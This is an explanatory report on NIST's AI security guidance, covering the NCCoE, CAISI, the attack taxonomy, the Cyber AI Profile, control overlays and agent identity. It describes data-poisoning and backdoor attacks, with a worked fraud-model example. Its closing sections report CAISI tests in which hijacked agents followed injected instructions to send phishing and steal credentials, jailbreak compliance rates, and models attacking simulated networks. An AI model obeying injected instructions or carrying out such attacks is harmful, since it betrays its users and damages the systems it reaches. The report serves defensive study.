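# The NCCoE's AI security guidance and its place in NIST's AI standards work

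## The NIST offices that work on AI security and the guidance they produce

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies to build and document example solutions to cybersecurity problems. Established in 2012, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Its current work covers four areas: AI, data protection, enterprise systems, and the embedded systems that run factories and infrastructure.

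The NCCoE is one of several parts of NIST that work on AI security. Other NIST staff wrote the agency's general framework for AI risk and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a separate center tests AI models. Their documents overlap in subject and have similar names, and an organization securing an AI system will probably encounter most of them. This section explains which part of the work the NCCoE does itself and what it takes from the rest of NIST.

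### Who does what

Most of NIST's AI security guidance comes from its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). According to the front matter of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, ITL's responsibilities include security and privacy standards for federal information systems, except those concerning national security. Companies can also use these documents. ITL also has an AI program, which NIST says provides measurement science, guidance on testing, and standards.

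The NCCoE is part of ITL's Applied Cybersecurity Division. According to NCCoE's *About the Center*, a NIST principal investigator leads each project and manages a team of experts. Some of these experts come from a federally funded research center that the nonprofit MITRE has operated for NIST since 2014.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a separate NIST center that serves as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, and works with other NIST offices on guidelines for securing AI systems. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". NIST has also changed the name of COSAiS, its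 project on security controls for AI, to COSIS. Earlier documents use the old names.

The main outputs divide among the offices as follows.

| Office | Output | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITL's AI program | AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing all kinds of AI risk | Version 1.0 dates from January 2023; NIST is revising it |
| ITL | NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and of their mitigations | Current edition dates from March 2025 |
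| ITL | Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which adapt NIST's catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, to AI | In development |
| NCCoE | Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI | NCCoE is reviewing comments on a preliminary draft |
| NCCoE | Work on the identity and authorization of AI agents, systems that act through software tools with limited supervision | NCCoE is reviewing comments |
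| CAISI | Tests of AI models, and guidelines on how to evaluate them | Tests continue; a draft guideline is open for comment until February 2027 |

### From concept paper to practice guide

The NCCoE runs three types of project. In a technology demonstration, companies sign formal agreements and the center builds a working system from their products. In an exploration project, staff study a specific problem with informal outside help and publish resources on it. A Community Profile adapts one of NIST's frameworks to a sector or technology, also through informal collaboration. The NCCoE (2026) counted 22 active projects and more than 180 formal collaborators in a draft portfolio from January 2026.

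The center often starts work on a new subject with a concept paper that outlines a problem and a possible scope and asks the public for comments. It also gathers a community of interest, which NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile* (the project page for the Cyber AI Profile under its new title) describes as a group of professionals who share expertise and problems to guide a project. Workshops and smaller working sessions follow.

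The Cyber AI Profile followed this process. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, the concept paper stage confirmed that people wanted guidelines and that the existing Cybersecurity Framework was the right place to start. A workshop and a summer of working sessions in 2025 then shaped the preliminary draft, which drew more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions. A Community Profile goes through successive drafts until NIST publishes a final version.

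A technology demonstration has a longer road, which the center sets out in NCCoE's *How We Work* and NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*:

1. The NCCoE publishes a draft project description for public comment. The final version describes the security problem and includes a draft architecture for the solution.
2. It places a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the project's technical requirements.
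3. Interested companies send a letter that identifies the products and engineering expertise they offer. NIST takes the letters first come, first served, and checks each offer against the project's scope and requirements.
4. The companies that NIST accepts sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory.
5. In the center's laboratory, the companies help to install and configure their products and to fix problems of interoperability, while the NCCoE settles the final architecture.
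6. The NCCoE documents the result, usually as a practice guide in NIST's Special Publication 1800 series. The guide maps the solution to the Cybersecurity Framework and gives the steps that another organization needs to recreate all or part of it.

NCCoE's *Mission & Vision* promises a reference design, a list of components, configuration files and relevant code, so that a system administrator can reproduce the build. The center's guide to zero trust, an approach to security in which a network trusts no user or device by default, covers 19 demonstrations with 24 vendors.

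Companies contribute hardware, software and expertise. US companies can also join a standing partnership program, in which they help identify new projects and may send guest researchers to the center. NIST does not endorse participants' products or recommend them over others on the market. Its selection process would give little support for such a recommendation, because any product that meets the requirements can be included if the company applies early enough. The NCCoE also aims for modular designs, so that readers can swap one component for another with equivalent inputs and outputs. A practice guide is good evidence that a particular set of products can work together to meet a standard, but weak evidence that they are the best products for the job.

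The NCCoE seems to have had no AI project of this kind under way in January 2026. Its portfolio lists the companies under CRADAs for projects in its three other areas, but none for AI. The NCCoE was interested in a technology demonstration on the identity of AI agents, but that project was still forming.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF is the broadest of NIST's AI documents. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and ITL's AI program led the work. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after several drafts and workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents it as suitable for any sector and any use of AI. It addresses risks to individuals, organizations and society, so it covers harm that an AI system does to people as well as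 harm that an attacker does to the system.

The core of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST breaks down into categories and then into subcategories, each a short statement of something an organization should have in place. Suppose that a bank wants to use a model to assess loan applications. With the functions in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, its work would look roughly like this:

- Govern concerns the bank as a whole. It sets policies and responsibilities, decides how much risk it will tolerate, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and makes rules for software and data from third parties.
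- Map concerns the context of this one model. The bank documents the model's purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people whom its errors could hurt. At the end it should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure is testing. The bank chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and tests the model before deployment and regularly afterwards. It also documents the risks that it cannot measure.
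- Manage is the response. The bank uses the test results to monitor the model and to act on problems, for instance by recalibrating the model or withdrawing it.

The Govern function applies throughout the other three. NIST expects most users to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the cycle as the system and its surroundings change. An organization with few resources may pick only some of the categories.

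Under Measure, the bank tests for trustworthiness, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) divides into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system consistently does what it is meant to do ("valid and reliable"), is safe, and is "secure and resilient". The people behind it are accountable for it and open about it, and they can explain how it works and what its output means. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which requires its makers and users to control harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and it considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST offers no formula for such cases and leaves the choice to the organization, which should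 make it openly and be able to justify it.

Because the framework is general, NIST expects people to adapt it through profiles. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes use-case profiles for a specific setting, such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles for models or activities that many sectors share, such as the use of large language models. An organization can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then compare the two to find the gaps. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

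The next profile, for critical infrastructure, is still only a plan. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short document NIST released on April 7, 2026, sets out what the profile should do for operators who want to use AI in their office systems and in the equipment that controls physical processes. It gives examples of such systems with features that would make them more trustworthy: an AI agent that responds to cyber incidents within tested guardrails, plant monitoring that is hardened against adversarial input, and a robot with a fail-safe controller.

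The adaptation addresses what these operators need more than others do. Their equipment may be old and spread over long distances, and they often require deterministic behavior, meaning that the same input always produces the same action. When something fails, the system has to degrade gracefully or stop safely. Sheh and Stanley also stress robustness against attack at every stage of a system's life. The profile should help operators give these requirements to developers and suppliers in a form they can act on. ITL, rather than the NCCoE, is running the project, but its working method resembles the NCCoE's. According to NIST's *Concept Note* page, ITL is forming a community of interest for the project.

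### Why security has its own documents

The AI RMF covers security briefly, in a two-paragraph passage on "secure and resilient" systems. It defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or changes and degrade safely when necessary. A secure system is one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by protecting against unauthorized access and use. The AI RMF lists three common concerns: adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and the theft of models or data through the system's interfaces. For guidelines, it refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its older Risk Management Framework for information systems.

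The functions add little to this. Under Measure 2.7, the security subcategory, an organization evaluates and documents the security and resilience it identified in the Map function. The bank would learn that it should test its loan model against attack, but not which attacks to try or which safeguards to install.

The general cybersecurity documents fill part of the gap, since an AI system is also software and has many of the same weaknesses as other software. But in *AI Research*, NIST acknowledges that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address several attacks specific to machine learning. These include evasion, in which an attacker misleads a trained model with crafted inputs; model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its outputs; and membership inference, in which an attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training data.

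There are at least two reasons to keep this guidance separate from the AI RMF. First, NIST says that threats and solutions in AI security are changing very rapidly, and a separate document can be updated as they change. The taxonomy of attacks has a 2025 edition, while the AI RMF is still at version 1.0. Second, the readers differ. In the discussions that led to the Cyber AI Profile, NIST heard that cybersecurity staff and AI staff have little training in common and use different terms, and that security chiefs, already busy, wanted additions to the frameworks they knew. This is why the Cyber AI Profile is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF.

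### The NCCoE's smaller AI projects

Dioptra is a software platform that lets researchers run attacks against machine learning models and measure how well defenses work. The NCCoE showed a first version in July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). The software remained in pre-release until July 26, 2024. The full release added a web interface, user authentication and a record of every element of an experiment so that others can reproduce the result, a NIST spokesperson told SC Media for *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST presents Dioptra as a tool for the Measure function of the AI RMF. In its January 2026 portfolio, the NCCoE planned to make Dioptra easier to use and apply it to genomic data.

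The NCCoE says that it built the Dioptra platform, while NIST elsewhere credits ITL researchers. Both can be true because the NCCoE is part of ITL. A 2025 report lists the project's contact, Harold Booth, as a member of ITL's Computer Security Division, which does not house the NCCoE. It is probably fairest to call Dioptra an ITL tool that the NCCoE develops and demonstrates.

The NCCoE's project on bias in AI was more clearly the center's own, and it was meant to go through every stage to a practice guide. In the final project description of November 2022, NIST (2022) proposed combining commercial and open-source technology with Dioptra, starting with credit underwriting, the decision whether to lend to an applicant. The team would also study how bias and cybersecurity affect each other. According to the NCCoE's *Now Available*, a Federal Register notice was due within months. By January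 2026, the center's portfolio no longer listed the project as active, forming or concluding.

The NCCoE chatbot is an internal pilot that helps staff search and summarize cybersecurity guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. In June 2025 the center published a report on the pilot, *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* by Booth, Grayson and colleagues, which presents technical and security lessons from a first implementation. The center later reissued the report to show more clearly what the tool could do that a generic language model could not, and took comments until September 11, 2025 (NCCoE, 2025). It plans further publications on threats to such systems.

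The NCCoE's project on autonomous vehicles is at an earlier stage. The center is assembling a public dataset and a testbed of difficult and adversarial road conditions, and it planned to publish white papers in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, the NCCoE's list of AI projects, also includes adversarial machine learning as finished work, but NIST credits its taxonomy on that subject, NIST AI 100-2, to ITL as a whole.

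## How an attack on an AI system is traced to specific security controls

A bank needs three NIST resources beyond the AI RMF to learn which attacks to expect and how to respond. NIST AI 100-2 describes the attacks, the Cyber AI Profile identifies the security outcomes that matter most, and COSAiS provides specific safeguards. Only NIST AI 100-2 was final in December 2026, so tracing an attack to a safeguard still meant relying partly on drafts.

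### NIST AI 100-2 and the classes of attack

The current edition of NIST AI 100-2 is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Vassilev works in ITL's Computer Security Division, and the co-authors include staff of Northeastern University, Cisco and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). They developed a common vocabulary from published research on attacks and defenses, and they want other standards and practice guides to use it.

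The taxonomy has separate parts for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Within each part, the class of an attack depends on several things:

- The attacker's goal. An attacker may want to make the system useless (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract information from it (privacy). For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the restrictions on what a model will produce.
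- The stage of the life cycle. Some attacks take place while a developer trains the model, others after deployment.
- The attacker's access. One attacker can change training data or the model itself, while another can only send queries.
- The attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between.

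An attacker who poisons training data to make a model worse for everyone is attacking its availability. If the attacker wants wrong answers on only a few chosen inputs, the attack is targeted poisoning, which violates integrity. In backdoor poisoning, the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. Defenders need different tests for each kind of attack, because a general fall in accuracy is much easier to notice than an error on a few inputs.

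The 2025 edition gives each class an identifier, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning, so that other documents can refer to it precisely. It also has much more on generative AI than the previous edition, published in January 2024, and adds material on the security of AI agents.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that most known defenses lack theoretical guarantees and that defenses can conflict with other goals. For example, training a model on examples of attacks makes it more robust but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning is particularly hard to defend against, and much of the advice for countering it is conventional security, such as restricting access to the training data, validating the data and recording its origin. This matters for the rest of NIST's approach because SP 800-53 already has controls of this kind.

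In October 2019, the NCCoE released NISTIR 8269, a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. NIST AI 100-2, the current taxonomy, has almost the same title and appears to be its successor, but it is much broader and has different authors. It would be fair to credit the NCCoE with an early attempt rather than with the current taxonomy.

The March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 was still current in December 2026, although Vassilev described the report in a slide presentation as "maintained annually". NIST did upload a corrected file in April 2025, and in June 2025 it noted another error to fix in a future update.

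### The Cyber AI Profile and its priorities

The Cyber AI Profile starts instead with the defender's existing security program. It is based on CSF 2.0, which lists 106 outcomes, called subcategories, that an organization should aim for. These fall into 22 categories under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each subcategory has a code, such as PR.DS-11 for the Protect outcome on creating, protecting and testing backups.

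The preliminary draft is by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Two of the nine authors are NIST staff and the other seven worked for MITRE at the NCCoE. They went through the subcategories and added considerations specific to AI, drawing on a literature review, expert advice and the public sessions of 2025. They did this separately for three focus areas:

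- Secure is about protecting the organization's own AI systems, including their data and supply chains.
- Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for example to sort through alerts, and about the risks of doing so.
- Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or to find vulnerabilities faster.

Each subcategory has a proposed priority for each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. Keeping software patched (PR.PS-02), for example, has priority 3 under both Secure and Defend but priority 1 under Thwart, because attackers using AI could target poorly maintained code. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect organizations to change it. It is best read as experts' advice on where to start, because it isn't based on measurements of risk.

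In many places the draft's only advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", so a security team knows it can leave those parts of its program alone. Other parts of the draft are unfinished. The glossary is empty, and many entries under Thwart have a note that AI-specific references are still to come.

The draft's links to NIST's other documents are also uneven:

- For SP 800-53, the authors copied the controls from an existing table that matches them to CSF 2.0. The lists are therefore the same as they would be for any other kind of system.
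- They cite NIST AI 100-2 in many rows, but as a whole document. A reader who wants to know which attack a row addresses has to work it out from the text.
- They mention the AI RMF in the introduction but do not match its subcategories to those of CSF 2.0. A footnote explains that NIST is revising the AI RMF and will include it in a future version. The nearest thing to a link is in two rows on staff training, which cite one action from the AI RMF's profile for generative AI.

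NIST published the draft on December 16, 2025, discussed it at a workshop on January 14, 2026, and closed comments on January 30. The NCCoE then held three more working sessions in April and May on changes to the Profile's elements, more technical content, and usability. In December 2026 the NCCoE still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". The next version is planned as an initial public draft, so there should be at least one more round of comments before the final text.

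### SP 800-53 and the control overlays

An outcome such as "backups are tested" does not specify who does what or how often. SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls, is more specific. Each control has a code and a name. For example, AC-06, Least Privilege, limits users and programs to the access they need. Many controls also have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets after the code.

Federal agencies must choose their security controls from SP 800-53, while the Cyber AI Profile is voluntary for everyone. The requirement comes from FIPS 200, a NIST standard that the Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes compulsory for agencies. The Act does not impose this duty on a private bank, and national security systems follow separate rules. An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach would do, then starts from the matching baseline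 set of controls and adapts it.

However, contracts can make voluntary guidance compulsory. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, expects the Pentagon to consider the Profile when it writes a new AI security requirement. The firm bases this forecast on precedent, as the Pentagon has often made compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory.

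COSAiS applies SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, each a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system. The project belongs to ITL but grew out of the NCCoE's community. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* introduced the overlay group to the Cyber AI Profile community of interest as a new subgroup formed in response to feedback from the Profile's first workshop.

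NIST plans overlays for five use cases:

1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model.
2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI.
3. Using a single AI agent.
4. Using several AI agents together.
5. Developing AI systems.

The overlay for predictive AI comes first. NIST released an annotated outline of it in January 2026 for the Profile's second workshop (NIST, 2026). The outline covers two business workflows, one in which a company predicts equipment failures from its own sensor data and one in which it screens resumes that job applicants submit from outside the company. Both include models that run on the company's premises and models that a third party hosts.

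NIST first matches the attacks in NIST AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organization should already have, assuming that the system is of moderate impact and that the organization has implemented the whole moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the remaining controls to the use case.

That assumption keeps the overlay short, and it is reasonable for a federal agency, which needs a baseline anyway. It is a big assumption for a company that has never used SP 800-53, because the overlay builds on a program the company doesn't have. NIST seems aware of the problem, since it asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to assume are already in place and said it would revisit the point.

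The outline has full entries for 11 sample controls and a list of 48 more that NIST may include. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add them. The other five are already there, and NIST explains how they apply to AI. NIST does not propose to change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. Nearly all the new material is explanation. For example, NIST explains that the least privilege rule covers training pipelines and AI agents as well as people. NIST also recommends when to scan for vulnerabilities, which the catalogue leaves to the organization. It recommends a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

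Even for agencies, the overlay will probably be more guidance than requirement, because NIST intends organizations to tailor the controls and apply them as needed.

As of December 2026, NIST had not released a draft overlay for public comment. The latest item on its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was the January outline.

### An example: poisoned data in a fraud model

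Suppose a bank buys a model that detects fraudulent payments and fine-tunes it on its own records. A contractor labels each past payment as fraudulent or legitimate. A criminal group bribes one of the contractor's employees to label some fraudulent payments as legitimate, choosing ones that resemble transfers the group plans to make. After fine-tuning, the model lets those transfers through. It works normally on almost everything else, so the bank's usual accuracy tests don't detect the problem.

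The bank's security team could trace this attack through NIST's documents as follows.

| Document | Entry that applies | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Measure 2.7: AI system security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" | It should test the model's security and record the result |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), an integrity attack on predictive AI at the training stage | The attacker needs access to training data, and overall accuracy is a poor warning sign |
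| Cyber AI Profile | ID.AM-07 (priority 1 under Secure): "Inventories of data and corresponding metadata for designated data types are maintained" | It should track where training data came from and who changed them |
| COSAiS outline | CM-02, Baseline Configuration, and RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | It should include data pipelines in its record of approved settings and scan AI components for weaknesses |

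ID.AM-07 is the best match in the Profile, because Megas and colleagues say there that modified data could be a sign of poisoning. Several other rows also apply:

- GV.SC-03 (priority 1) is about supply chains. The bank should treat data as seriously as it treats software from a supplier, which in this case includes the labels from its contractor.
- ID.RA-04 (priority 1) is about the likelihood and impact of threats, and data poisoning is one of the examples.
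- PR.DS-01 (priority 1) is about protecting stored data.
- PR.DS-11 (priority 2) would help after the attack. If the bank has kept clean copies of its training data and earlier validated versions of the model, it can recover quickly.

These priorities fall under Secure. The bank should also read the Defend column, because fraud prevention is among the examples of AI-enabled defense. Under GV.SC-01 in that column, Megas and colleagues describe a related attack on a model that learns continuously from network activity. An intruder repeatedly sets off the alarm without doing harm, until the model learns to treat the behavior as a false alarm and stops reporting it. Fraudsters could try the same thing on a bank whose model updates itself every day. The draft's remedy is to turn off continuous learning or to validate the data before the model learns from it.

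The last row of the table is the weakest. CM-02 and RA-05 are the only sample controls that NIST has matched to NISTAML.024, and neither would do much against a bribed employee who enters false labels through an approved channel. Some of the more useful controls are elsewhere in the outline:

- AC-06, Least Privilege, would limit which accounts can reach the training data. NIST has matched it to poisoning that attacks availability (NISTAML.013), but not to targeted poisoning.
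- Real-time system monitoring, an enhancement in the System and Information Integrity family, is supposed to catch attempts at poisoning, according to its own description. The only attack that NIST lists for it is model extraction (NISTAML.031).
- SR-04, Provenance, is probably closest to what the bank needs. It is one of the 48 further controls, for which NIST has not yet written any guidance.

A team that looked up only the attack's identifier would miss most of the relevant safeguards, so for now it would need to read the whole list. This is unsurprising, since NIST describes the outline as incomplete.

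### Do the layers overlap, and are they too late?

Security chiefs told NIST they preferred additions to the frameworks they already know, and NIST gives this as its reason for publishing several documents about the same problem. A security team could reasonably complain about the number of documents.

The poisoning example mostly supports NIST's choice not to create a separate AI security framework, which would have to repeat a lot of conventional security guidance. Under PR.DS-01, Megas and colleagues warn that corrupted data can ruin a model, but say the mitigations are the same as for other software, such as encryption and backups. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend largely conventional protection against targeted poisoning.

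The Profile and the overlays also have different purposes. Digital Health Insights, a health technology news site, points out that NIST has long paired high-level frameworks with technical catalogues, and sees them as another such pair. Participants in the Profile's first workshop seem to have wanted both, since NIST started the overlays in response to their feedback. But these participants chose to attend a NIST workshop, so they may be more comfortable with NIST's frameworks than most companies are.

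The overlap is more of a problem where the Profile and the overlay outline both list SP 800-53 controls, because the two lists were compiled separately. For PR.DS-01, eight of the Profile's 14 controls also appear in the outline. For ID.AM-07, the row that best fits the poisoning case, none of the Profile's three controls appear in the outline, though a privacy enhancement to one of them does. The lists differ partly because the outline leaves out baseline controls for which AI raises no specific risk. A bank that used both documents would still have to reconcile the lists itself. NIST could fix this fairly easily by having the Profile's next draft refer to the overlays instead of the general table.

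The complaint about lateness is stronger. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn may explain part of the delay. In the January outline, NIST moved the target for the overview volume and the predictive AI overlay to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June 2026, but it missed that date too. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed, which now looks optimistic.

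The delay does less harm than it might because anyone can use the drafts now, and much of their advice is to apply existing controls. The delay matters more for newer kinds of systems, where existing practice offers less guidance. NIST plans to publish the overlay for AI agents last.

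## How the NCCoE and CAISI divide the work on AI agents

The overlays for AI agents won't be ready for some time, but two NIST centers already work on agents directly. The NCCoE wants to show how an organization can identify an agent and control its access to data and tools. CAISI tests the models that agents run on and has asked the public how to secure agents in general. The division is fairly clear, except that both centers have asked for advice on prompt injection, an attack that puts malicious instructions into the text a model reads.

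### The NCCoE's concept paper

On February 5, 2026, the NCCoE published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They begin by noting that organizations have let software act automatically for well over a decade. An ordinary script does the same thing every time, so an administrator can give it exactly the access it needs. But an agent decides how to reach a goal, and the paper raises the question of how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

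They propose five areas of interest:

- Identification: access systems should be able to tell an agent from a person and apply the right limits, from human approval of its actions to full autonomy.
- Authorization: the organization decides which rights an agent has and enforces them on the basis of the agent's identity.
- Delegation: an agent that acts for a user has a link to that user, so that someone remains accountable.
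- Logging: records connect each action to the agent that took it.
- Data flows: the organization tracks where prompts and input data came from and takes this into account when it decides what the agent may do.

The NCCoE is considering six main standards and technologies for the project. All but the Model Context Protocol apply to users and software in general.

| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
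| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Provides tokens that let software use a service within set limits |
| OpenID Connect | Builds on OAuth to confirm who a user is |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Decides on access from the attributes of users and data, with policies that can change after an event |
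| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects models and agents to outside tools and data, using OAuth for authorization |

Booth and colleagues suggest three use cases, all inside an organization. In the first, agents help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents. In the second, agents analyze security information and recommend or take action, which is riskier because the data are so sensitive. In the third, agents develop and deploy software.

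The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, because an organization has less control over them and sees less of what they do. Booth and colleagues say that later work could cover public-facing agents and those of private individuals. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation and language models that use only their training data, so the NCCoE's own chatbot would be out of scope. The boundary between agents and retrieval is blurry, because they define an agentic system as one that fetches information in response to instructions and "potentially" takes an action, and an assistant that only reads files is close to plain retrieval.

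### An example: an office agent

Suppose an employee of the bank asks an agent to write a briefing for a client meeting. The agent needs to read her calendar and the client's files. The NCCoE has not settled on a design, but one based on these standards could work like this:

1. The bank registers the agent under its own identifier, separate from the employee's. SCIM creates the accounts it needs and can remove them later.
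2. When the agent starts, SPIFFE gives it a cryptographic identity, with which it can prove to other systems that it is the registered agent.
3. The employee signs in through OpenID Connect and makes her request. An OAuth server issues a token that lets this agent read her calendar and one client folder on her behalf for, say, 15 minutes. The token does not let it change files or send email.
4. The agent connects to the calendar and the file store through MCP, and both check the token. An NGAC policy could still block a particular file, for example one that the bank has marked as confidential.
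5. Each service logs which agent made the request, for whom, and what it opened. The bank also keeps a record of the files that went into the briefing.

The quick alternative is for the employee to give the agent her own password. The agent could then open everything she can, and the logs would attribute all its actions to her. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the concept paper, describe this kind of password sharing as common in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that draws on the public comments. They also warn against long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who steals them. They recommend short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and point to a protocol that ties a token to its rightful holder.

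Good tokens don't solve every problem in the example. Booth and colleagues ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. The employee may be allowed to see each file, but the combined briefing could reveal something she should not know. Booth and colleagues also ask how the bank could change the agent's permissions when the agent gains access to a new tool halfway through a task.

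### CAISI's requests, standards and tests

In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information on securing AI agents (docket NIST-2025-0035). Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, responded with use cases from companies adopting agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

In February 2026, CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's aims for the initiative are that people can adopt agents with confidence, and that agents work securely for their users and can interoperate. These aims are much broader than the NCCoE's project, but the two overlap because an agent that works for a user needs some form of delegated authority.

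CAISI's testing is its more distinctive contribution. In January 2025 the center studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent act against its user.

In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that it had built with universities and federal agencies. The main security results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model:

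- Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.
- R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's restrictions. The figure for the US models was 8%.

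CAISI also found that the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The hijacking result is the most useful one for a bank choosing a model for its office agent, but it is only a ratio. It doesn't show how often an agent based on a US model would be hijacked, and the bank's own agent would have different tools and instructions. The models tested are also more than a year old.

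CAISI's 2026 evaluations concentrate on new Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, and its performance on safeguards and security mixed. The latest evaluation, published on September 17, covers the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

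A joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026 shows how CAISI measures such capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of task that the institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working attack, using 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

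The other task, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average results were:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

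The agent is the attacker in this test, rather than the victim as in the hijacking test. The Kimi K3 results could therefore help the bank decide how quickly to patch its systems, but they are almost no help in predicting whether its office agent would follow instructions in a malicious document.

### Two methods, and prompt injection

| | NCCoE | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How can an organization identify an agent and control its access? | What can a model do, and how easily can someone hijack or misuse it? |
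| Method | Build an example system from commercial products | Run models through benchmarks and simulated attacks |
| Usual partners | Technology vendors and organizations that use their products | AI developers, other agencies and UK AISI |
| Use to a bank | Instructions it can adapt | Evidence for choosing a model |

The NCCoE has not built anything for agents yet, so its column describes a plan.

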